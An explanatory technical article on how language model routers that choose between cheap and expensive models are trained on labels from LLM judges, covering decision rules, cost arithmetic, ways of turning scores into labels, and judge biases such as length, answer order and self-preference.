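# Training Language Model Routers on Labels from LLM Judges

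## What a router does and where its training labels come from

A language model router is a program that picks which of several language models will answer each query. Companies use routers mainly to save money. Providers charge by the token (a word or a piece of one), and their largest models cost many times more per token than their small ones, but a small model's answer is just as useful for a good share of everyday queries.

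Most routers learn from past queries, each labeled with the model that should have answered it. The labels are based on scores for the models' answers, and these scores often come from another language model, called a judge. The judge's standard for a good answer therefore affects which queries appear to need the expensive model.

Suppose someone types "Is this contract valid?" into an office assistant that can call a smaller, cheaper model or a larger, more expensive one. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) uses illustrative prices for September 2026, at which a query with 600 input tokens and 400 output tokens costs about 0.06 cents on the cheapest tier and 1.5 cents on the top tier, 25 times as much. The paper also uses the contract question to show that length is a poor guide to difficulty. The question is four words long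 and may call for legal expertise, while a request to extract every email address from a long document is easy.

Escalating a query means sending it to the larger model. "Smaller" and "larger" refer here to cost and capacity, and the larger model's answer is not always better. *FrugalGPT* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared commercial models on a set of financial headlines and found that GPT-4 was wrong on about 6% of items that a much cheaper model got right.

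### Choosing before there is an answer

To save money, a router has to choose a model before either one has written anything, by predicting from the query text how their answers would compare. Generating both answers and then choosing between them would cost 1.56 cents at the prices above, which is more than the larger model costs alone.

A cascade instead calls the smaller model first, checks its answer, and calls the larger model only if the answer fails the check. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) makes the same distinction, describing routing as a single decision about the query and cascading as a sequence of attempts. Every query in a cascade incurs the cost and delay of the smaller model, and escalated queries add those of the larger one. Ignoring the cost of the check, a two-model cascade is still cheaper than always calling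 the larger model if the share of answers accepted exceeds the smaller model's price divided by the larger model's. At the illustrative prices of 0.06 and 1.5 cents, that threshold works out to 4%, so cost rarely rules out a cascade.

A cascade can check the first model's answer before deciding whether to call the second, while a router that works from the query alone cannot. Elbakoury and colleagues give a toy case in which two models are each right half the time, independently of one another. Any fixed mixture of the two is also right half the time. A cascade with a perfect checker keeps the first model's correct answers and tries the second model on the rest, so it is right 75% of the time. Perfect checkers don't exist for most tasks. For example, a check that an invoice total is a number will accept the wrong number.

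A system can also call several models and pick the best of their finished answers. *Doing More with Less* (Varangot-Reille, Bouvard and colleagues, 2026), a survey of routing, leaves out such methods because they put performance ahead of cost. *Beyond Monoliths* (Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues, 2025), a position paper led by the router company Martian, describes both judges that supply training data for a router and judges that compare answers after several models have replied. A judge that picks the wrong finished answer spoils one reply, but if a judge systematically mislabels a kind of training query, the router can learn to misdirect such queries for as long as it is in service, with no judge checking its choices.

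### The decision rule

How much better does the larger model's answer have to be? Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-Router*, write the rule compactly. Let *m(q)* be the expected gain in quality from using the larger model on query *q*, and let *w* be the value the operator places on the extra cost, in the same units as quality. Then the router should escalate when

*m(q)* > *w*

and use the smaller model otherwise.

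For questions with a right answer, the gain on a single query is 1 if only the larger model is right, −1 if only the smaller one is, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average gain over many similar queries is the larger model's success rate minus the smaller model's. If the larger model gets 90% of some kind of question right and the smaller one 70%, *m(q)* is 0.2. An operator would escalate those questions with *w* at 0.1 but not at 0.3.

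The number *w* follows from prices. Suppose a right answer is worth ten cents more to the operator than a wrong one. Escalation costs an extra 1.44 cents at the illustrative prices, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 0.144. If the price gap halves, that threshold falls to 0.072, and some queries that should have gone to the smaller model should now go to the larger one, even though neither model has changed. Elbakoury and colleagues point out that, for routers in general, a cutoff tuned to one price gap does not carry over to another.

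Their paper also distinguishes this rule from the more familiar one of using the cheapest model that is good enough. Suppose two types of query are equally common and cost the same to escalate, and the quality bar is 0.80. Escalation raises quality from 0.79 to 0.80 on the first type and from 0.81 to 1.00 on the second. Under the good-enough rule, the router escalates only the first type and gains 0.01, when it could have gained 0.19 by escalating only the second. The decision should depend on the difference in quality between the models, which a label built from the smaller model's score alone leaves out.

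In a cascade, the operator has already paid for the smaller model's answer when deciding whether to call the larger model. The operator therefore weighs the expected gain, given that answer, against the larger model's full price plus the price of any further checks. At a price ratio of 25 to 1, the full price is only slightly more than the difference between the two prices (1.5 cents instead of 1.44), but the gap grows as the two prices get closer.

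Routing saves little money unless the router can predict which queries the smaller model will get wrong. In another of the paper's examples, the smaller model is right 90% of the time and the larger one 99%, but nothing in the query text reveals which 10% the smaller model will miss. To reach 98% overall, the operator must send about 89% of the traffic to the larger model, which cuts the bill by a factor of only 1.12. The router's training labels therefore have to capture how the gap between the models varies from query to query, because the average gap is not enough to route on.

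### Four sources of scores

Nobody knows *m(q)* in advance. The usual way to estimate it is to collect a set of queries, run every candidate model on each of them, score all the answers, and train the router to predict the scores or the winner from the query. With *N* queries and *M* models, there are *N* × *M* answers to generate and score. Moslem and Kelleher note that such data are expensive to collect and to keep up to date as new models appear. In *Routing Should Pay for Itself*, Lai, Bian and colleagues (2026) divide that initial expense by the router's saving per query to get the number of queries it must serve to break even. They also found that a router often doesn't need all the scores. On four benchmarks, their method kept competitive or better routing quality with roughly 33 to 41% of them.

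Their formula shows how much the price of a score matters. Suppose an operator labels 10,000 queries for the contract assistant's two models, and the finished router keeps three quarters of the traffic on the smaller one. Generating the answers costs 156 dollars, and the router saves 1.08 cents per query compared with always using the larger model, so it breaks even after about 14,000 queries. Now add a human scorer at one dollar per query. The break-even point moves to about 940,000. (The dollar is an assumption for the sake of the sum, and qualified experts would presumably charge more.)

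When a question has an answer key, a program can score a model's response at almost no cost. For a multiple-choice question, it checks whether the model chose the correct letter, a procedure called exact match. For a coding question, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. But people also ask assistants for advice, summaries and drafts, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a training set restricted to questions with clear answers may not resemble the queries a router receives in everyday use.

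Experts can score open-ended answers, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of what a good answer must contain. Zhang and colleagues treat both expert ratings and answer keys as the gold standard, meaning the labels that people accept as authoritative for a task. Expert rating is slow and expensive, so the datasets stay small. HealthBench, a benchmark of healthcare conversations, has 5,000 examples.

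User preferences are easier to gather in bulk. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, visitors send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer or declare a tie. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) started from 80,000 of these votes. The data were still sparse, because the site hosted many models and the average pair accounted for less than 0.1% of the comparisons. The team had to group the models into ten tiers and treat votes between tiers as votes between "strong" and "weak" models. A more basic worry is that a visitor who can't check a medical claim may well vote for the answer that reads better.

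Labels can also come from judges, which are language models instructed to score an answer or compare two. A judge needs no answer key, so it can handle open-ended queries that exact match cannot. It also costs far less than an expert. Ong and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to build about 120,000 comparisons for around $700, which works out to about 0.6 cents each. The cost was low partly because a public dataset, Nectar, already contained GPT-4's answers, so they paid only for the smaller model's answers and the judge's verdicts.

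The judge's labels also helped. On MT Bench, a set of open-ended questions, the best router trained with them had to send 13% of queries to GPT-4 to recover half of the quality gap between the two models. The same design trained on user votes alone needed 25%, and random assignment needed about 49%. But a language model also grades MT Bench, so the router may simply have learned preferences that the two judges share. The result on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, is stronger evidence. All four router designs did worse than random assignment when trained on votes alone, and better than random once the team added the judge's labels. Ong and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to training queries that resembled the test queries more closely, so the result shows that cheap labels in large numbers can be useful, but not that the judge's verdicts were accurate.

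### A short history

The early systems and the models they chose between are now outdated, but later work still builds on their designs. FrugalGPT, published in May 2023, was a cascade. For the headlines task, where the goal was to identify which way the gold price had moved, Chen and colleagues trained a small model to predict whether an answer was correct. Their system asked the cheap GPT-J first, then another model, J1-L, and went on to GPT-4 only if both answers scored too low. It cost 80% less than GPT-4 alone and was 1.5% more accurate. The largest saving the paper reports at matched performance is 98%.

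In *Hybrid LLM*, Ding, Mallick and colleagues (2024) trained a router to choose between two models before calling either. They trained it on the gap in quality between the two models' answers, and it cut calls to the larger model by up to 40% with no drop in measured quality. They call a query "easy" if the smaller model's answer comes close to the larger model's in quality, even if a person would find the question hard. They considered having GPT models rank the answers but found it too expensive, so they used the BART score, which uses a small language model to estimate how probable one text is given a reference text.

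By mid-2024 cost was less of an objection. RouteLLM combined user votes with either the judge's comparisons or some 1,500 exam questions with an answer key. Almahairi (2024), *Building an LLM Router for High-Quality and Cost-Effective Responses*, is a tutorial by a RouteLLM co-author for the computing company Anyscale. It relied entirely on a judge because the team had no human labels for the scores. GPT-4 rated the smaller model's answers to more than 109,000 training queries from one to five stars, using its own answers as the reference. For simplicity, the tutorial assumed that GPT-4's answers always earned five stars. Labels made this way cannot record cases, like those in the headlines data, where only the larger model is wrong.

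Routers have since become far more elaborate. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) reports that in LLMRouterBench, a large comparison, several sophisticated routers did not consistently outperform simple baselines.

### Turning "good" into a number

All four sources have to turn a vague quality into a score, and the procedure for doing so is called an operationalisation. For example, one railway company might count a train as punctual if it reaches its last station within five minutes of the timetable, while another might apply that limit to every stop. A train that runs twelve minutes late all afternoon but catches up before the last station is punctual for the first company and late for the second, even though both recorded its times correctly.

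Whether an answer counts as correct also depends on how it is scored. *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (Garg and Sagtani, 2026) scored the same answers to multiple-choice questions with a judge and with exact match. Exact match checked only the final letter, while the judge's scores also depended on the quality of the reasoning and whether the answer was complete. A curt reply with the right letter could therefore pass exact match but fail with the judge.

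The choice of procedure directly affects what a router learns. The labelling metric is the score used to compute the training labels, and a query's oracle label is the model it should go to according to that metric. Garg and Sagtani, for example, use the cheapest model whose answer earns full marks from the judge. An oracle label can be wrong because it depends on the judge's scores. If the judge does not give full marks to a larger model's curt but correct reply, the query can look like one that gains nothing from escalation, and the router will learn to treat similar queries the same way.

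## How scores become training labels

To train a router, the operator has to turn the judge's scores for several answers to a query into one label for that query. The operator usually sets a passing score and labels the query with the cheapest model that reaches it, but also has to decide what to do when no model passes. Garg and Sagtani's study is a useful example of this procedure because they published their counts for each outcome.

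The 51,689 queries come from six public datasets. About 16,000 are from ChatGPT conversations that users shared (ShareGPT), 15,000 are short instructions (Alpaca), 10,000 are medical exam questions (MedQA), and nearly 10,000 are exam questions on many subjects (MMLU). The remaining 420 are programming tasks from HumanEval and MBPP. Four models from Google's open-weight Gemma 4 family, with roughly 2, 4, 26 and 31 billion parameters, each answered every query once.

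The 26-billion-parameter model then served as the judge and scored all 206,756 answers, including its own. It gave 0 to incorrect or unhelpful answers, 1 to partially correct or incomplete ones, and 2 to correct and complete ones. Only a 2 counted as a pass. Garg and Sagtani list the model's grading of its own answers as a limitation.

| Cheapest passing model | Queries | Share of all queries | Share of solved queries (calculated) | Share of Alpaca training labels |
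|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 26,016 | 50.3% | 60.7% | 79.3% |
| 4 billion | 7,223 | 14.0% | 16.8% | 10.0% |
| 26 billion | 6,785 | 13.1% | 15.8% | 6.5% |
| 31 billion | 2,855 | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| None | 8,803 | 17.0% | – | – |

The counts add up to seven fewer than the number of queries, a difference too small to affect the percentages. A query is unsolved if no model reaches the passing score on it. Because 17.0% of queries are unsolved, a router that picks one of these four models can reach this judge's passing score on at most 83.0% of queries.

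The label also depends on how the operator ranks the models by cost. The 26-billion-parameter model uses only about 4 billion of its parameters for each token, and its median response time was 2.8 seconds, against 2.7 seconds for the 4-billion model. It passed on 63.3% of queries, compared with 54.0% for the 4-billion model. More than 7,000 labels are for the 4-billion model, although it is clearly worse than the 26-billion model and hardly faster.

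*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Amazon, ranks seven models separately for each query. Claude 4.5 Sonnet marks each model's answer as correct or incorrect, and the best choice is the fastest model with a correct answer. The smallest model answers 33.2% of the test queries correctly but is the fastest correct model on only 26.6%, because it sometimes writes such long answers that a larger model finishes sooner.

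An operator can't build labels like these from ordinary usage logs, which show only how the chosen model did. If a large model succeeded, the log doesn't show whether a small one would have succeeded too. Li and colleagues simulated such logs by revealing the result of one randomly chosen model per query. Many of their routers then trained on the queries where that model was right, with that model as the label. On average, the routers trained on these logs picked a correct model 24.7 percentage points more often than routers trained on all the results, but they wasted far more time. The router that did best with all the results found the fastest correct model on 39.6% of queries, but on only 15.9% when it was trained on the logs.

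### When no model passes

Researchers have handled unsolved queries in different ways. *Select-then-Solve* (2026), whose router chooses among six reasoning strategies instead of among models, leaves them out of the training data but counts them as errors when evaluating the router. In *VL-RouterBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, the ideal router used as a reference point sends them to the cheapest model. RouterWorld seems to have no unsolved queries in its test set, since its perfect router scores 100%, which requires at least one model to answer each test query correctly.

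When every model fails, the decision rule implies falling back on the cheapest one, since escalation gains nothing. This assumes that all failures are equally bad, but on Garg and Sagtani's scale, a query counts as unsolved even if the smallest model gives a useless answer (a score of 0) and the largest gives a partly correct one (a score of 1).

The fallback also assumes that the judge was right to fail every answer. If the largest model's answer was correct, the fallback labels the query for the model least likely to solve it. Leaving unsolved queries out avoids this mistake, but then the router trains without some of the hardest queries it will receive in use. Labeling them for the largest model is the cautious option, but if the judge's scores are right, it often wastes money because that model failed them too.

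Garg and Sagtani don't explain what they did with unsolved queries when they trained their routers. They trained on Alpaca queries with four possible labels, none of them for "no model". The smallest model accounted for 79.3% of the labels. In one place they describe this figure as its share of all solvable queries, but by their own counts that share is 60.7% (26,016 of 42,879).

The Alpaca results suggest a better explanation, that Garg and Sagtani labeled unsolved queries for the smallest model. That model passed on 66.4% of Alpaca queries, and another 13.4% were unsolved. Dropping the unsolved queries would have made the smallest model's share of the labels 76.7%. Labeling them all for the smallest model would have made it 79.8%, which is within half a point of the reported share. They can't all have been labeled for the largest model, because its share was only 4.2%, less than the 13.4%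 that were unsolved.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the unsolved queries went to the smallest model. The explanation doesn't account for half a percentage point of the 15,000 queries, or about 75. If it is right, the smallest model failed roughly one in six of the queries labeled for it, and a router has no way to distinguish those labels from the ones for queries the model solved.

### How the cheapest-passing rule tilts the labels

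Under this rule, if the judge mistakenly passes even one cheaper model's answer, a query that needs an expensive model gets the wrong label. Suppose that only the largest of four models can solve a query, and that the judge wrongly passes each of the other answers 10% of the time, independently. The query gets the right label only if the judge rejects all three wrong answers, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The other 27% of the time, the label is a cheaper model that can't solve the query. With seven models, as in RouterWorld, the label would be wrong 47% of the time.

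The judge's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since a judge that misses an error in one answer may well miss the same error in another. If the mistakes always coincided, the figure would stay at 10% no matter how many models there were.

The judge can also fail correct answers. If it fails the largest model's correct answer 10% of the time, some of these hard queries count as unsolved. Labeling unsolved queries for the smallest model then raises the share of hard queries labeled for a cheaper model from 27% to 34%.

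Wrongly failed answers can also move labels upward, but not nearly as far. If all four models solve an easy query and the judge wrongly fails each answer 10% of the time, the label moves off the smallest model in 10% of cases. It nearly always goes to the next model up, and it reaches the largest model in fewer than one in a thousand cases. The largest model therefore loses the label on more than a quarter of the queries that only it can solve and gains almost no easy ones.

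Garg and Sagtani's counts can't show how often any of this happened, but they do show that a smaller model sometimes passed where the largest failed. The largest model passed on 66.9% of queries and at least one model passed on 83.0%, so only smaller models passed on the remaining 16.1%. The same subtraction gives about 1% for the programming tasks, 8% for MedQA, 14% for Alpaca, 20% for ShareGPT and 21% for MMLU. Some of these differences may be real, since a small model can sometimes answer a question that a larger one can't. Others may come from lucky guesses or from errors by the judge.

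The comparison between the two smallest models on Alpaca is more troubling for a router. Both passed 66.4% of the queries, so moving all the traffic from one to the other would not raise the pass rate. Yet 10% of the training labels name the 4-billion-parameter model, because it passed those queries and the smallest model failed them. Since the two totals are equal, the smallest model must have passed about as many queries that the larger one failed. The rule gives those queries the same label as the queries that both models passed.

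An operator who treated the share of labels favoring the 4-billion-parameter model as the benefit of using it would therefore expect a ten-point improvement and get none. The labels could still be useful if the query text predicted which model would pass. But with only one answer from each model, it is hard to tell a consistent difference between them from chance.

### Labels that keep more of the score

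Using a passing score discards information. Suppose a judge gives the smaller model's answer to the contract question 7 out of 10 and the larger model's answer 9. The label is the larger model if the passing score is 8, and the smaller model if it is 7. In the second case, the label is the same as if the two answers had been equally good.

Almahairi started with labels that named one of two models, GPT-4 or the cheaper Mixtral, and found that they gave too little signal to train a robust router. The tutorial therefore uses the judge's 1-to-5 rating of Mixtral's answer as the label. The router predicts a probability for each of the five scores from the query alone, and the probabilities of a 4 and a 5 are added to give the chance that Mixtral's answer will be good enough. For the query "What challenges did FDR face while in office", the router predicts a 35% probability of a 4 and 62% of a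 5, for a total of 97%. The operator can choose how high this total must be before a query goes to Mixtral, without relabeling the data.

Most of the scores were high. Almahairi balanced the data so that each model was the right choice for half of the queries, which left 29,504 of the original 109,101. If the balancing kept every query from the rarer group, as balancing usually does, the judge had scored Mixtral below 4 on about 13.5% of the original queries.

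Assuming that GPT-4 always deserves a 5 can produce wrong labels, as one of the tutorial's sample rows shows. The query is about the longest word in a sentence. GPT-4's answer is "Yes", while Mixtral's begins "No, 'station' is not the longest word". The judge gave Mixtral a 5. The two answers contradict each other, so at least one is wrong, but both count as excellent in the data. If GPT-4 was right, the query should have been routed to GPT-4, but it is labeled for Mixtral.

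A pairwise label records which of two answers the judge preferred. Ong and colleagues used three outcomes: a win for the stronger model, a tie, or a win for the weaker one. Their router estimates the probability that the stronger model will win and sends it the query if that probability reaches a threshold. Ties are useful because they record cases where the stronger, more expensive model's answer was no better.

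The expected gain from escalating a query depends on how often the smaller model wins as well as how often the larger one does. Suppose the larger model wins 40% of the time on two kinds of query. On the first kind, all the other comparisons are ties, while on the second, the smaller model also wins 40% of the time. If a win is worth one point to either side, escalation gains an average of 0.4 points per query on the first kind and nothing on the second. A router that applies a single threshold to the larger model's chance of winning treats the two alike. Pairwise labels also leave out the size of each win, so a slightly clearer summary counts as much as a corrected medical error.

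Another approach is to score every model's answer and train the router to predict all the scores. Xue, Zheng and colleagues (2026) did this for multi-turn conversations in *MultiTurnRoute*. Five models from the Qwen3 family answered about 160,000 turns, and DeepSeek-V3.1, a judge they had first compared with human raters, scored each answer from 1 to 10. They chose separate scores over pairwise comparisons partly to save work, since five models need only five scores per turn, while comparing every pair would take ten judgments.

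The router learns to predict each score by minimizing the squared error. For each turn, it then picks the model with the highest value of

(1 − *λ*) × predicted quality − *λ* × predicted cost,

where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how much the operator cares about cost. With two models, this amounts to escalating when the predicted gap in quality exceeds the gap in cost multiplied by *λ*/(1 − *λ*). It is the same rule as *m(q)* > *w*, with *m(q)* measured in the judge's points.

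Cost enters only when the router chooses a model, so the labels stay valid when prices change. Prices don't always rise with model size. In the price list that Xue and colleagues used, the 14-billion-parameter model cost $1.40 per million output tokens and the 32-billion-parameter model cost $0.64. With cheapest-passing labels, by contrast, if the provider made the smaller model the cheaper one, the correct label would change for every query that both models pass.

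Scoring answers separately also has a weakness, because an improvement from 2 to 4 counts as much as one from 7 to 9, even though the first may replace one useless answer with another. The operator has to decide how much a point matters at different places on the scale, and setting a passing score is a crude way to do this.

Conversations are harder to label, whatever form the labels take, because the best model for one turn may depend on which models wrote the earlier replies. By the fourth turn, five models could have written the first three replies in 125 different combinations. Xue and colleagues kept the labelling manageable by giving every model the same history, taken from the replies in the original dataset. Each label therefore applies to a conversation in which some other model wrote all the earlier replies.

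All of these labels can be averaged over several attempts. In *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026), a small model answers each mathematics question eight times, and the label is the share of correct answers. A question it gets right five times out of eight receives a label of 0.625, whereas a single attempt would give 0 or 1. *From Sampled Outcomes to Capability Distributions* (2026) also rewords the queries between attempts. This method generally improved routing across several kinds of router, but the extra answers add to the cost of labelling.

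### What to do with ties

Several models often do equally well on a query, and the forms of label differ in how they handle these ties. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026) reports that at least two differently priced models tied for the best result on 94.7% of queries in RouterBench, a collection of recorded answers from 11 models. The cheapest-passing rule assigns all of these queries to the cheaper model. Predicted scores and pairwise wins don't include a preference for the cheaper model, so unless the operator adds one, small differences in the router's predictions determine which model is chosen.

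Those differences tend to favor the expensive model. When an expensive and a cheaper model had done equally well, a router trained to predict scores ranked the expensive one higher 97.6% of the time. A router trained on pairwise wins did so 81.6% of the time, and one trained to name the winning model did so 53.0% of the time, close to chance. Lai, Chen and Ye traced most of the preference to each model's average predicted score. The router predicts higher scores for a model that is better overall, even on queries where the other model does equally well.

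A router that subtracts cost from predicted quality, like the one in MultiTurnRoute, has some protection against this, as long as its error in predicting quality is smaller than the cost penalty. Lai, Chen and Ye tested routers that pick the highest-scoring model within a budget, so a generous budget removes the penalty. They addressed this by adding training pairs in which the cheaper of two equally good models ranks higher. The pairs helped slightly on all four benchmarks. On RouterBench, their router matched the strongest model's quality at 89.1% of its cost with the extra pairs and 89.3% without them.

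## What judges and answer keys each count as a good answer

An LLM judge's standard for a good answer comes partly from the instructions an operator writes and partly from the judge's own tendencies. An answer key also sets a standard, but a much simpler one.

### Scoring two answers with a published rubric

*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) publishes its judge's complete instructions, so anyone can see how an answer would be judged under them. The paper presents a router that keeps learning while in use and holds average spending under a limit. Taberner-Miller tested the router with three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Large and Gemini-2.5-Pro) on prompts from nine public benchmarks, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge.

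The judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 on reasoning quality (40% of the total), instruction following (30%) and communication quality (30%). Reasoning earns 0.9 or more only if every step is correct and clearly justified. It earns 0.5 to 0.6 if the approach is reasonable but important steps are wrong or missing, and at most 0.2 if the approach is completely wrong or there is no coherent reasoning. When a prompt doesn't call for several steps, the reasoning score covers factual accuracy and depth of explanation instead. None of the three scores measures only whether the final answer is right, and the judge doesn't see a reference answer, although most of the benchmarks have answer keys or tests.

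Suppose the prompt is "A jacket costs $80 after a 20% discount. What did it cost before?" One model replies "$100", which is right. Another explains in a tidy paragraph that 20% of $80 is $16, adds it back and gets $96. That is wrong because the discount was 20% of the original price, not of $80. The scores below are invented but fit the rubric's descriptions.

| Answer | How the judge reads it | Reasoning (40%) | Instructions (30%) | Communication (30%) | Total |
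|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "$100" | Right, but shows no working | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| "$96" with working | Misses the mistake | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.93 |
| "$96" with working | Sees one faulty step | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.77 |
| "$96" with working | Sees a completely wrong approach | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.61 |

The wrong answer wins if the judge misses the mistake, and can win even if the judge notices it. A more generous judge might give the answer "$100" a reasoning score of 0.9, which would raise its total to 0.84. The rubric doesn't specify how much credit for reasoning to give an answer that shows none.

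A separate score for correctness would help, but putting more weight on reasoning wouldn't, since the short answer scores poorly there too. If correctness counted for half of the total and the existing scores shared the other half, "$100" would get 0.82, and "$96" would get 0.385 if the judge spotted the mistake or 0.965 if it didn't.

Small differences in style can greatly affect a router's choices. On Taberner-Miller's test prompts, Gemini-2.5-Pro averaged 0.932 and Mistral-Large 0.923, and Gemini cost about 28 times as much per request. Communication makes up 30% of the total score, so an average difference of 0.03 in communication scores would account for the entire gap. Taberner-Miller also compared the judge with two others, but all three used this rubric, so the comparison can't show whether its weights suit a given use. The weights may be sensible for a mathematics tutor, but they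 make less sense for a program that only needs the price.

### Strictness and reference material

A judge's labels can also depend on how literally it is told to apply its instructions. *Fast Models, Slow Evidence* (Li, 2026) evaluated two fast classifiers, LAYA and JEV, that make small decisions for AI agents, such as whether a retrieved passage is relevant to a question. To check the datasets' labels, Li had a language model judge relabel a sample of cases without seeing the original labels. The sample included 114 cases that both classifiers had got wrong. When Li changed the judge's instructions from a strict reading to a lenient one, 32 of its labels for those cases (28%) flipped.

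Most of the flips came from the meaning of "relevant". The dataset counts a passage as relevant if it bears on the question, even if it doesn't contain the answer. Cases that both classifiers got wrong are probably more ambiguous than most, so the 28% can't be used to estimate how many labels would flip in a router's training data. But those labels can be ambiguous in the same way. If a model answers "Is this contract valid?" with "Probably, but a lawyer should check the signature clause", a lenient judge might pass the answer and a strict one might fail it for not giving a verdict.

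A judge without reference material has to rely on what it learned in training. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) measured the effect on RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied documents, with the errors marked. Showing the judge the documents raised the share of marked errors it found from 65% to 91%. Under a second way of matching the judge's comments to the errors, it found 95% without the documents and 92% with them. The second method counted an error as found if the judge quoted the passage containing it, even if the judge's comment was about something else. The first result is therefore better evidence that the documents help.

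Reference answers can also mislead a judge. Almahairi's tutorial used GPT-4's answers as references, so when GPT-4 was wrong, the judge could mistake a correct answer for a wrong one.

### What a judge notices and what it values

Two judges with the same instructions can still choose different winners. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this happens because judges disagree about which qualities each answer has (perception) or because they give those qualities different weights (prioritization). In the study, 21 judges compared 50,013 pairs of answers. Each judge picked an overall winner and, in separate comparisons, the answer with more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail.

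Judges that picked different winners mostly agreed on how the answers differed but disagreed about which differences mattered more. They agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, compared with 91.9% for judges that picked the same winner. Both figures exclude two judges whose choices depended strongly on the order of the answers. On one pair of home workout plans, the remaining 19 judges split 11 to 8 over which was better. All 19 rated the second plan more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict on insight rated the first more insightful.

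Judges agreed much less on the attributes that matter most for questions with a right answer, and different priorities can't explain those disagreements. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on which answer did better on final-answer correctness only 66.0% of the time, and on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time. Balanced random choices would agree 50% of the time.

To measure prioritization, Cao and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts each judge's overall choices from its attribute comparisons. Each weight in the model measures how strongly an attribute is associated with the judge's choices. A judge's weights stayed nearly the same when the team fitted the model to different halves of the data, but weights differed considerably between judges. Gemma-4-31B put more weight on following instructions than on correctness, and Gemma-3-27B put more on empathy than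 on correctness.

The team then kept the judges' attribute comparisons and fitted new weights to each dataset's labels. Average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and it rose for all 21 judges. Even with the new weights, more than a quarter of the verdicts disagreed with the labels.

An operator could use the same method to bring a judge closer to the priorities of a particular service. Listing the criteria in the prompt gives less control, because it doesn't set how much weight the judge gives each one. The labels used for fitting also reflect particular priorities. Longer answers tended to win in Nectar, the dataset that supplied RouteLLM's GPT-4 answers, but to lose in the PPE Best-of-K dataset. A judge fitted to one dataset could easily become worse at matching the other.

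### Length, order and self-preference

Recent measurements are mixed on whether judges prefer long answers, as they are reputed to. In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) had six judges score answers one at a time from 1 to 10. Padding an answer lowered GPT-4o's average score slightly, from 9.12 to 8.78, while adding factual errors lowered it to 4.00. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave answers with factual errors even lower average scores, 3.38 and 3.22.

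However, the original answers came from the 50 questions with the highest scores, so padding had little room to raise their scores. The experiment shows that padding doesn't improve an excellent answer's score, but it is much weaker evidence about whether padding can raise a mediocre answer to a passing score.

LLM judges can do much worse on direct comparisons. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) tested 50 open-weight judges on the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer looks better on the surface. The judges agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both answer orders. On the easy part, the median agreement was 89%. Always choosing the shorter answer would have scored 79.9% on the adversarial part, because the worse answer was usually longer. Answers to ordinary queries are unlikely to be so deceptive, but a router's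 training data can contain some pairs like these.

A judge's preference for length favors whichever model writes more, which isn't always the larger one. On the HumanEval programming tasks, Garg and Sagtani's smallest model wrote 65% more tokens than their largest. A preference for confident, well-organized prose would inflate the larger model's advantage if that model writes that way more often, but would shrink it if the smaller model has learned to write that way without having the same knowledge.

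When a judge compares two answers, their order can also affect the verdict. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, swapped the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of them and Llama3-8B on 76.2%. Even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro were inconsistent on nearly a quarter of difficult comparisons. If an operator always puts the larger model's answer first, any bias toward the first answer will favor the larger model. Asking for a verdict in both orders and treating reversals as ties removes that advantage but doubles the cost of judging.

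Feng and colleagues attribute much of the inconsistency to what they call situational preference, in which a judge applies different criteria to different pairs of answers to the same question. Having the judge write a rubric for the question first reduced inconsistency within pairs by 16.1%. It also reduced contradictions across a set of answers, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, by 11.0%. Human raters were also inconsistent on about a third of pairs in complex tasks.

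The evidence on whether judges favor their own answers conflicts. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used a set of medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked it. Hiding which model wrote each answer removed only about 8% of the bias. But *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference on any part of its rubric after controlling for quality and for two judges that gave inflated scores. Kimi K2.6 had the largest raw gap between the scores it gave its own work and those it gave others' work, but nearly every other judge also rated its work highly.

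A third paper, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), proposes a fairer test. A judge that got a hard question wrong may vote for its own wrong answer simply because it can't tell which answer is right. The test compares that vote with the judge's vote for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model and counts only the excess as self-preference.

Judges may also favor models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work by Pombal and colleagues that found this even when judges scored answers against a rubric. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) explores response style and the data used in later stages of training as possible factors in self-preference, and models from one developer may well share both.

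In Garg and Sagtani's pool, all four models come from the judge's family, so a preference for that family wouldn't necessarily favor one model over the others. A preference for its own answers would help the 26-billion-parameter model, which was also the judge. Under the cheapest-passing rule, extra passes for that model would take labels away from the 31-billion-parameter model or turn unsolved queries into solved ones. ParetoBandit avoids the most obvious conflict because its judge and the models it routes to come from different companies.

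### What an answer key leaves out

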